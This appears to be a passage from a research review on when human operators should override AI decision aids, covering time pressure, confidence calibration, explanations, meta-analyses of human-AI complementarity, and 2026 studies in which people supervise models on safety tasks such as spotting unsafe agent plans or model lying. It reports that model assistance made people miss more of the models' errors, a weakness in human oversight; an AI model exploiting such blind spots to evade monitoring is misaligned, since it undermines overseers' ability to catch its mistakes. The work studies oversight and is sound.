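Spending more time on one case usually leaves less for others. With the AI's advice first, people without timers spent 76 seconds on each puzzle and averaged 77%, while people with timers spent 41 seconds and averaged 74%, a difference in scores small enough to be due to chance. Over 100 puzzles, the slower group would spend almost an hour longer to earn three more points. In a 20-minute session, a person at the faster pace would finish about 29 puzzles and earn about 22 points, while one at the slower pace would finish about 16 and earn about 12.

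The slower pace made people more critical of the AI. They accepted 41% of its wrong and second-best recommendations, compared with 59% under time pressure. The slower pace would make sense if mistakes had serious consequences or if there were few cases.

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied a service job in the laboratory. Participants made recommendations to customers who arrived quickly or slowly, and had a better algorithm, a worse one or none. They were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when their workload was heavy and when the algorithm was better. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the better one gave better recommendations and those with the worse one gave slightly worse recommendations.

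People would have benefited from working faster in every condition, but an algorithm's advice helped them serve customers faster only when the workload was heavy and the algorithm was the better one. This is partly because deciding whether to take advice takes time. In later rounds, people with the better algorithm and a heavy workload increasingly accepted its advice by default and worked especially quickly.

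Habits that people form in a busy period can continue into a quiet one. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students searched for targets in two sessions with a 95% reliable aid. Some had to hurry in both sessions, some in neither and some in only one. Students who had hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they still had to hurry, because they kept following the aid even when they had time to overrule it. Similarly, in the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, which switched timers on and off every five minutes, people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared.

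Following the aid was a good habit to learn when the aid was 95% reliable. But an operator who learned that habit with a good aid and then switched to a poor one would keep accepting errors they had time to catch. Habits can also distort experiments that give the same people both short and long time limits, because behaviour under the short limit can carry over and make extra time look less useful than it is.

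### What operators can find out in the extra time

More time improved unaided performance in the luggage, face and puzzle tasks, but by different amounts. Doubling the time for a bag raised people's sensitivity (d′) from 1.96 to 2.81 across trials with and without the aid, about what the square-root rule predicts. Viewing a pair of faces for five times as long raised unaided accuracy only from 63% to 68%, whereas the rule predicts about 77%. Extra time lets someone searching a bag reach parts of the image they would otherwise have missed, but someone comparing two faces has usually seen all of both within a couple of seconds and spends the rest of the time on the same features.

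A person who is right 68% of the time can add almost nothing to an aid that is right 92.3% of the time. Under the formulas given earlier, the best policy was to accept almost every verdict, whether participants had two seconds to decide or ten. They instead scored 12 to 15 percentage points below the aid's own accuracy, even though they knew how reliable it was. A passport officer could use extra time to ask the traveller a question or request a second document, but the participants had only the two photographs.

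People judging aircraft were in a much better position to override their aid, because they were nearly as accurate as it was and their errors were independent of its errors. People with ten seconds per bag were more accurate than their aid, so they were often right when they disagreed with it.

The hurried puzzle solvers did well for a different reason. They averaged 51% accuracy alone, well below the AI's 70%, but reached 74% to 76% with its help. The AI's recommendation came with a reason, an intermediate symptom that the person could check against the rules on the screen with less work than solving the whole puzzle. When checking is this easy, even a hurried operator who is much less accurate than the aid can catch some of its errors.

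Checking a recommendation can also take more time than the operator has. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject an aid's choice of uninhabited vehicle for each mission. People used the aid less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25, and showing them more about how the aid reached its advice did not remove the difference.

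## Whether operators know when the aid is wrong

An organisation that allows overrides relies on operators to judge when the aid is wrong. How far it can trust their judgement depends on two separate skills.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is *calibrated*, or justified in the earlier sense, when it matches accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It *discriminates* when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Psychologists also call this metacognitive sensitivity.

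Suppose an aid chooses between two possible answers and is right in 80 of 100 cases. In 25 of the cases it lacks some of the data, and there it does badly. Three imaginary operators say how likely each recommendation is to be right:

| | 75 cases with full data (aid right in 72) | 25 cases with missing data (aid right in 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator C | 80% | 80% |
| Operator D | 96% | 32% |
| Operator E | 99% | 60% |

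Operator C is perfectly calibrated but has no reason to reject one recommendation rather than another. Operator D is also calibrated, and can tell which recommendations are more likely to be wrong. D rejects the 25 doubtful recommendations, correcting 17 errors and introducing eight new ones, which raises accuracy to 89%.

Operator E separates the two groups as well as D but trusts the aid too much. E thinks every recommendation is more likely right than wrong, so E never overrides. A supervisor who knew E's record could fix this by having E reject any recommendation E is less than 70% sure of, and E would then reach 89% too. No such rule could help C. An operator can identify which recommendations to reject only through discrimination, while calibration helps the operator decide how much doubt is enough to reject one.

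A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 50% for C, no better than guessing, and 87.5% for D and E.

### Confidence in oneself, in the aid and in an override

Operators can be confident in their own answer, in the aid generally, or in their decision to override a particular recommendation. Each kind of confidence can change independently of the others.

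In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) analysed data from 34 people who judged which way a cloud of dots was heading and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On some trials people chose freely, and on others they had to follow a system's choice. The system was worse than the participants, about as good, or better. After each trial, people rated from 1 to 8 how confident they were that the choice had been right, and then found out whether it was.

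Participants' average confidence in the system's choices rose with its reliability, from 4.98 to 5.43 to 5.80, while their confidence in their own free choices stayed between 5.8 and 6.0. They had clearly noticed how good the system was. But these averages combine right and wrong choices, so they don't show whether participants recognised the system's individual mistakes. Participants also either chose for themselves or had to obey the system, so they never had the chance to override it.

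In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) also found that people trusted a more reliable aid more but were no more confident in their own correct decisions. The 193 participants, mostly students, each chose between two uninhabited vehicles for 120 missions. An aid recommended one of the two, and it worked without error on 65% of missions for some people and on 90% for others. Trust was 3.14 on a five-point scale with the better aid and 2.30 with the other. Gegoff and colleagues analysed confidence only for correct decisions, so it is unclear whether people were less sure of the harmful overrides.

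Few experiments measure confidence in overrides directly. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) does so in the last of its three experiments. In it, 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. A face recognition program was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one block of 40 pairs, people answered first and saw the program's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They then gave a final answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

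People who overrode the program by keeping their first answer were more confident when the program was wrong than when it was right, so their confidence helped indicate whether the program was wrong. They didn't give their ratings as probabilities, so we can't tell whether their confidence was calibrated.

By the published rates, correct overrides made up 4.7% of all decisions, only slightly more than the 4.0% that were harmful overrides. Joint accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 92.5% for the program and about 88% for people's first answers. The 0.7-point lead over the program could easily be due to chance. People were more confident in their correct overrides, so they would probably have done better by keeping only the ones they were surest of.

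### What people do when they disagree with the aid

Operators' behaviour can also show whether they know when they are right. When the operator and the aid disagree on a two-answer task, exactly one of them is right. An operator with useful self-knowledge will keep their own answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* bases its conditions for complementarity on such disagreements. Its central condition, Human Correction, holds if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the human disagrees with it and the final decision follows the human. The paper describes this as the behavioural sign of metacognitive sensitivity, but adds that it involves more than having confidence that distinguishes correct judgments from incorrect ones.

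Human Correction is the break-even condition applied to disagreements between the operator and the aid. An operator who is right in more than half of them meets the condition even by keeping all their own answers. Meeting it is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only when the aid is more accurate than the operator.

We can use the paper's counts from seven medical studies to calculate how often people kept their right and wrong answers when the AI disagreed. The last row gives the same information for the face-matching experiment.

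| Task | More accurate alone | Disagreements in which people were right | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Kept answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | AI | 44% | 91% | 84% | 46% |
| Heart traces | AI | 32% | 86% | 59% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | AI | 32% | 85% | 63% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | AI | 43% | 85% | 66% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | People | 52% | 90% | 19% | 83% |
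| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | People | 55% | 78% | 66% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | People | 58% | 64% | 23% | 79% |
| Faces (Kokje and colleagues) | AI | 36% | 84% | 41% | 54% |

All eight groups kept their right answers more often than their wrong ones, so they had some idea of when they were right. In the first four studies, this wasn't enough for them to improve on the AI. The radiologists reading knee scans kept 91% of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

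The clinicians achieved complementarity in the other three medical studies, but they were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the ulcerative colitis study, the clinicians' own answers were right in 55% of disagreements with the AI, and the answers they kept were right 59% of the time. People were much better at judging when to keep their answers in the X-ray and colorectal studies, and also in the face-matching experiment, where they were right in only 36% of disagreements but in 54% of those where they kept their answer.

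The paper's counts show that people kept at least 85% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, even in the four studies where they failed to improve on it. They did worse than the AI in those studies because they also kept most of their wrong answers. This suggests a different problem from the one the paper proposes, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. The endoscopists judging colorectal lesions gave way to the AI far more often and did better as a result.

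The paper reports no confidence ratings from the seven studies, so it doesn't show whether clinicians with more discriminating confidence made better overrides. It recommends that future studies measure both confidence and the quality of overrides.

### When advice changes how sure people are

Operators' confidence is less useful if they are as sure after wrong advice as after correct advice. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, which tests decision-making in organisations, people given correct advice were right 53% of the time and 63% confident on average. When the AI gave incorrect advice confidently, they were right 40% of the time and still 63% confident. When it gave incorrect advice with low confidence, their confidence was 56%. Each kind of advice was tested with different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the pattern.

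People can also seem to detect bad advice when they are only giving the answer they would have given without it. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and half of it was wrong. Participants agreed with 76% of the correct guidance and 43% of the incorrect guidance. Pearson and colleagues concluded that participants used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful.

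But someone who ignored the guidance would also agree with it more often when it was correct. Pearson and colleagues put unaided accuracy at 67%, based on an earlier study. At that accuracy, people who never looked at the guidance would agree with 67% of the correct guidance and 33% of the incorrect guidance. People who were given the guidance agreed with it about ten points more often in both cases, so they shifted toward wrong answers as much as toward right ones. Their accuracy was 66%, about the same as without it.

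Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, varied the adviser's confidence and accuracy separately. The 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots and gave the probability that they were right. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and could move their own answer as far towards the adviser's as they chose. People gave more weight to advisers with higher average confidence, even when those advisers were no more accurate.

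Participants also gave too little weight to good advisers. In the first experiment, an adviser 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant raised people's accuracy by 16 points, but they still ended up six points below the adviser and 12 below what they could have achieved by combining all their information. People made the same kinds of mistakes in the second experiment, even though they saw a summary of how accurate and how confident they and the adviser had been. How well people used advice depended on how well calibrated their own confidence was and how well it distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

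### Showing the aid's reasons

An aid can help operators judge its recommendations by showing how it reached them. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with 131 students and a version of the uninhabited-vehicle task. Each student had 25 seconds per mission to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them. The map also showed hazards, such as storms, that changed these figures. The aid recommended the better vehicle 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a hazard or miscalculated the hazard's effect.

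For 100 missions, students saw the recommendation and how much each factor mattered. For another 100, they also saw which hazards the aid had considered and how each had changed its scores, so they could check its reasoning against the map. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The joint accuracy below is calculated from the published rates.

| What the aid showed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Joint accuracy |
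|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| Recommendation and confidence | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 91% | 73% | 86.5% |
| Recommendation, reasons and confidence | 91% | 73% | 86.5% |

Seeing the reasons made people more accurate and about a second faster. They caught hardly any more of the aid's mistakes, although the display contained the evidence of each one. Their accuracy improved because they rejected good advice less often. Averaged over the groups with and without confidence labels, harmful overrides fell from about 10 to 7 per 100 missions, while correct overrides stayed at 18, so the share of overrides that were correct rose from 63% to 73%.

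All four combinations beat the aid's 75%. In 20 practice missions without the aid, students were right about 83% of the time, so they may have needed to see the aid's reasons in order to do better than they did alone. But the practice missions were their first attempts at the task, and they might have done better without it later.

Gegoff and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed participants either a moderate or a large amount of the aid's working. To score a hit, participants had to accept a correct recommendation and judge whether the information behind it was accurate. The fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%. Participants scored fewer hits with the less reliable aid when they saw the moderate display, but did equally well with both aids when they saw the fuller display.

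The fuller display didn't help people reject wrong advice. With the more reliable aid, people who saw the fuller display rejected 65% of the wrong advice, while those who saw the moderate display rejected 67%. With the less reliable aid, people who saw the fuller display rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with the more reliable aid examined how it worked less closely.

### Showing the aid's confidence

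The students in the 2024 experiment did use the confidence labels. When the aid was labelled "highly" confident, they accepted more of its correct recommendations (91% compared with 87%) but rejected fewer of its wrong ones (64% compared with 74%). These effects largely cancelled out.

The labels could not have helped much even if people had used them well. The aid was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident, so neither label was by itself a reason to override. Students scored about 82% on the somewhat confident recommendations, against the aid's 60%. They scored about 88% on the highly confident ones. Accepting all of those would have given them 90%, raising their overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

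A label can be more useful if it marks recommendations that are usually wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when its confidence was low. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, which was correct in most of those cases but meant also rejecting the quarter that was right.

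An aid's confidence, like a person's, can help someone choose only if it tends to be higher when the aid is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) concludes that an AI with this kind of confidence can help people make better decisions. In the vehicle experiment, the correlation between the aid's confidence and whether it was right was only about 0.35. Zonca and colleagues gave one of their advisers a correlation of about 0.7. Working with that adviser raised people's accuracy by 11 points, although they could have gained another eight.

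### Explanations of wrong answers

A common objection to explanations is that they also make wrong answers more convincing. An explanation that sounds equally plausible whether the aid is right or wrong can make people follow the aid more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

This didn't happen in the 2024 vehicle experiment. Seeing the aid's reasons made people more inclined to agree with it, but they rejected as much wrong advice as before, probably because they could check the reasons. A hazard missing from the aid's calculation was still visible on the map, much as the earlier puzzle solvers could check an AI's reason against the rules on their screen.

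That result doesn't hold for every display, and a display that lets people check the aid's advice helps only if they use it to check. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier vehicle study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which showing more of the aid's reasoning made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling it from right advice.

Across many kinds of task, explaining an AI's recommendations does little to improve people's performance. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. People who had an AI's recommendations with explanations did about half a standard deviation better than people with no AI, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

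Even that may be an overestimate. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest risk. Haag found no clear difference between explanations that showed which inputs mattered, those that gave similar examples and those that described what would have changed the answer. These figures measure overall performance, so the average gain could be small because people accepted right advice more often but rejected wrong advice less often.

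### Holding the advice back

Another approach is to let people form their own view before they see the recommendation. Kokje and colleagues compared showing the program's verdict alongside the photographs with showing it only after a disagreement:

| | Correct overrides | Harmful overrides | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict shown with the photographs | 5.4% | 5.6% | 92.3% |
| Verdict shown only after a disagreement | 4.7% | 4.0% | 93.2% |

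The difference in joint accuracy was not statistically significant. With the delay, people did significantly worse on the pairs the program got wrong and better on those it got right, although Kokje and colleagues had hoped the delay would stop people from accepting wrong verdicts. The delay seems to have helped mainly by making people more willing to give up their own wrong answers.

Kokje and colleagues point out that when someone made the same mistake as the program, no disagreement prompted them to reconsider. If those pairs are excluded, delaying the verdict looks better even when the program was wrong. But among the pairs the program got wrong, this leaves only those that people had already got right on their own, so the comparison is unfair to the people who saw the verdict from the start.

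In another of their experiments, 80 people could choose when to see the verdict. They asked for it on 27% of pairs, apparently when they were unsure, and then tended to follow it whether or not it was right. Overall, they were no more accurate than when they always saw it.

In a third experiment, 77 people always saw the program's verdict and could ask for its rating of how similar the faces were. They asked for the rating on 20% of the pairs the program got wrong and 12% of those it got right, a ratio of about 1.7, so they seem to have been slightly more suspicious of the wrong verdicts. When a program is right 92.5% of the time, rejecting its advice improves accuracy only if that ratio is above about 12, so suspicion this weak was a reason to look again but not to override. The rating gave people little to check, and those who asked for it did worse on the pairs the program got right.

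## Pooled experiments and tests with AI models

A single experiment can't show whether its result comes from the task, the aid or the participants. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, so the combination could be compared with either one alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

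The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy, error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results into 370 effect sizes on a common scale, Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that people with the AI scored 2.3 points lower on average than people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the same g means a difference of 4.6 points.

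| People with AI compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

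So the AI usually helped people, but on average, whichever of the two was better would have done better alone than the pair did together. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, as the operators in this report do, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to show whether there was a real gain.

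Results varied widely around these averages. Almost 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better party reflected something other than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular aid. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the better party was chosen after the scores were known. When people and AI are about equally good, the higher of their two noisy scores tends to be too high. This bias can't explain much of the loss where the AI was far ahead.

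### What the split says about overrides

The clearest pattern is that people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which had the same interface and equally accurate AI.

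| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The scores show only the net effect of the overrides. The AI made 27 errors per 100 cases on both tasks. On the birds, people with the AI got 17 more cases right per 100 than the AI did alone, so they made between 17 and 27 correct overrides and at most 10 harmful ones. On the hotel reviews, they made four more harmful overrides than correct ones per 100 cases. They could have overridden the AI four times and been wrong each time, or corrected all 27 of its errors and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones.

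The bird result requires some skill at choosing, since people who always kept their own answers would have scored 81%. The hotel result requires no such skill, because people who followed the AI in a random 78% of cases and used their own judgement in the rest would also have scored 69%.

An operator with one fixed habit could produce gains in some of the pooled experiments and losses in others. For example, one operator in the earlier calculations is 84.1% accurate alone and moves the cutoffs half as far as they should go. With an 80% reliable aid, this operator reaches 87.7% accuracy and beats both benchmarks, but with a 96% reliable aid, the operator is less accurate than the aid.

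An operator who is better than the aid makes more correct overrides than harmful ones just by ignoring it. The gain of 0.46 therefore doesn't show that people knew which of the AI's answers were wrong, or that any particular override was sound. The experiments also differed in many ways besides whether the human or the AI was better, so the split is only a correlation across tasks.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

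Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, searched the 74 papers behind this analysis for anything that might have helped people learn when to trust the AI. A typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any conditions in which people were told the correct answers.

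The average effect, relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, was 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, as the average effect was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may be more useful to people who later learn whether the AI's answer was right.

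This is weak evidence that feedback causes the improvement. No study in the pool gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, and the result for feedback with explanations rests on 24 effect sizes. In the orange-and-blue sorting task, people learned the right answer after every picture and still did worse than a 93% reliable aid. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to agree more with the better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. When the AI performs better than the person, much of what people can learn from feedback is to override it less.

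### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were traditional models that classify or predict. There was some reason to expect newer systems to do better. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since pooled experiments on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). Their software uses AI agents to find papers, decide which qualify and extract the numbers, and it repeats the search as new work appears. By October 26, 2026, it had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis.

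The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (−0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). The second result makes it unlikely that the earlier loss was limited to older kinds of model. It doesn't show that people have become worse at using AI, because its interval overlaps the one from 2024 and the estimate shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

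In 54 experiments, people working with AI were compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, whereas 451 compared them with people working without AI. Most researchers in this field therefore still don't report whether adding a person improved on the AI alone. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

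Having agents do the work adds another source of error. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second agent built on another company's model checked another 30. The second agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, which is reassuring, though the checks were small.

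Arrangements that gave people and AI different parts of a task did better against both benchmarks. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average effect of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. The newer result is also only a correlation, but it makes sense because a person who handles a part of the task that the AI does badly doesn't have to work out which of its finished answers are wrong.

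### Letting confidence choose between person and model

An organisation could also collect answers from people and an AI separately and use a fixed rule to choose between them. The operator would no longer decide when to override, but the rule would need some sign of which answer is right.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this in May 2026 in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions about expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its final answer. More than 420 people recruited online answered the same questions, with at least three people on each.

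On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer 49.9%. The human answer was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right about 78% of the time. Because the model was right and the human answer wrong on about 28% of questions, a rule could improve on the model only if it was more than three times as likely to choose the human answer when only the human answer was right as when only the model was right.

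Xu and colleagues tested rules based on confidence, after adjusting the stated confidence of both the humans and the model to match how often each was right on a separate set of questions. One rule used the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Another also required high human confidence. The best rules reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions out of 952. The study had almost no power to distinguish a gain that small from chance, and choosing the best of several rules after the test overstates the gain.

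The model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. On the questions about deception, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Low confidence also tends to mark questions that are hard for everyone. On the 122 test questions where the model's confidence was lowest, the model was right 37.7% of the time and people working alone were right 28.4% of the time, so handing all of these questions to people would have lowered accuracy on them by about nine percentage points. A useful rule has to find questions that people answer better than the model, and low confidence is only indirect evidence of that.

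### Help that mostly spreads the model's right answers

For the same difficult questions, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%, a difference of less than one question in 122.

When the model was right, the help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points. When the model was wrong, it raised accuracy by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. When the two cases are weighted by how often they occurred, about two-thirds of the improvement came from people adopting answers that the model already had right. This makes people more accurate than they would be alone, but it does not improve on the model's own accuracy. Xu and colleagues also noticed that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

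In their other form of help, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve the detection of deception. There, the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to correct errors on that point.

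### People with help make more of the model's mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the October 2026 paper that is the source of the terms "opportunity" and "risk" used earlier, follows up the May study with tasks closer to the supervision of AI, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The new study covers 3,957 questions, answered by 416 people and by two larger models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

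People and Sonnet were much more evenly matched this time. The most common answer among three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, while Sonnet was right and the people wrong on 15.5%, so a rule that always chose correctly between them would have reached 78.0%. People's errors overlapped less with each model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other, so a second model would have been a less useful check than a group of people.

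Some of this opportunity comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They looked for tasks on which both sides made mistakes and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. The 12.7% figure therefore applies to tasks that are hard for models, and it would be lower on the questions people ordinarily ask them.

The researchers then offered two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

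| | Three candidates (Sonnet) | Task in parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy without help where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy with help where the model was wrong | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with help corrected far fewer of the models' errors. With the three candidates, the share of questions on which people were right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. A perfect rule for choosing between the person's answer and Sonnet's would then reach only about 72% accuracy, compared with 78% when people had no help.

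Offering alternatives did little to stop people from choosing Sonnet's wrong answers. On questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three. The candidates appeared in random order and the model's ranking was hidden, so the answer itself or the reason given for it must have made the wrong answer attractive.

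The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers treat it as observational, so the people with and without help may have differed in other ways. Also, on two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. On one of those sets, accuracy with the three candidates fell by 26.3 points, and some of that fall is probably due to poorer advice rather than a change in how readily people accepted it.

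The results for detailed plans that were actually unsafe are more worrying for safety. Unaided people judged 89.7% of these plans correctly, compared with 81.2% when they had the three candidates and 84.9% when they had the task in parts. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so people may have become more willing to call a plan safe without becoming worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. Even so, that change is harmful if missing an unsafe plan is much worse than raising a false alarm.

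Routing by confidence did no better here than in May, although the even match meant that the rule now had to favour useful disagreements over harmful ones by a factor of only about 1.2. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single party, even with the best rule chosen for each combination after the test. Sonnet's stated confidence partly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones (73% on a measure where guessing scores 50%), but people were also wrong on most of the questions that Sonnet got wrong.

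People took much longer in some conditions but did not consistently become more accurate. The October paper recommends testing help that gives people evidence without the model's verdict. An earlier fact-checking study found that such help improved people's reliance on AI. This fits the vehicle and puzzle experiments, where people benefited from reasons they could check for themselves.

### A task on which experts are still ahead

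Most people in these two studies had no special knowledge of the subject. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with experienced researchers at judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a task that has no answer key.

Baig and colleagues had a model write the proposals and asked researchers to score them from 1 to 5. For each set, four researchers scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

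The margin of error for each model is about 10 points either way. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies agreement on only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

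Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance on this task.

If the researchers' preferences are right, a researcher can safely overrule a model on this task. Overruling an aid that is right 60% of the time requires a rejection ratio of 1.5. A researcher who is right 77% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the model's, has a ratio of about 3.3 just by keeping their own choice. But no one tested researchers who could see the model's choice, so it is unclear whether they would keep their advantage or adopt the model's mistakes.

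It is also unclear how well agreement measures correctness. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, and if researchers share a blind spot, a model without it would be penalized for disagreeing with them. One reader of *TASTE* objected on an online forum that the judges did not have enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Adding an AI may not help experts even where they are better than it. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports a study of whether published social science results could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI but no better than teams of people alone, so the result is not complementarity by the definition used here.

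### From weaker aids to stronger ones

GPT-5-mini is far from the strongest model now available, and most of the systems in the 2024 analysis are even older. The losses found when people override a better aid should also occur with stronger models, and will probably be larger. This is because the more reliable any aid is, the better an operator's overrides must be to improve on it, and in both laboratory and pooled results people have been slow to defer to better aids.

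The share of questions on which people can improve on the AI carries over less well. In the May study, people were right on about 29% of the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong. If a stronger model answered 95% of the same questions correctly and people were still right on 29% of its errors, they could correct it on only about 1.4 questions in 100, down from 8.9. The questions on which they would replace a right answer with a wrong one would rise from 28 in 100 to about 47. To improve on the AI, a rule for choosing the human answer would then have to select useful disagreements at more than 30 times the rate of harmful ones, instead of about three times.

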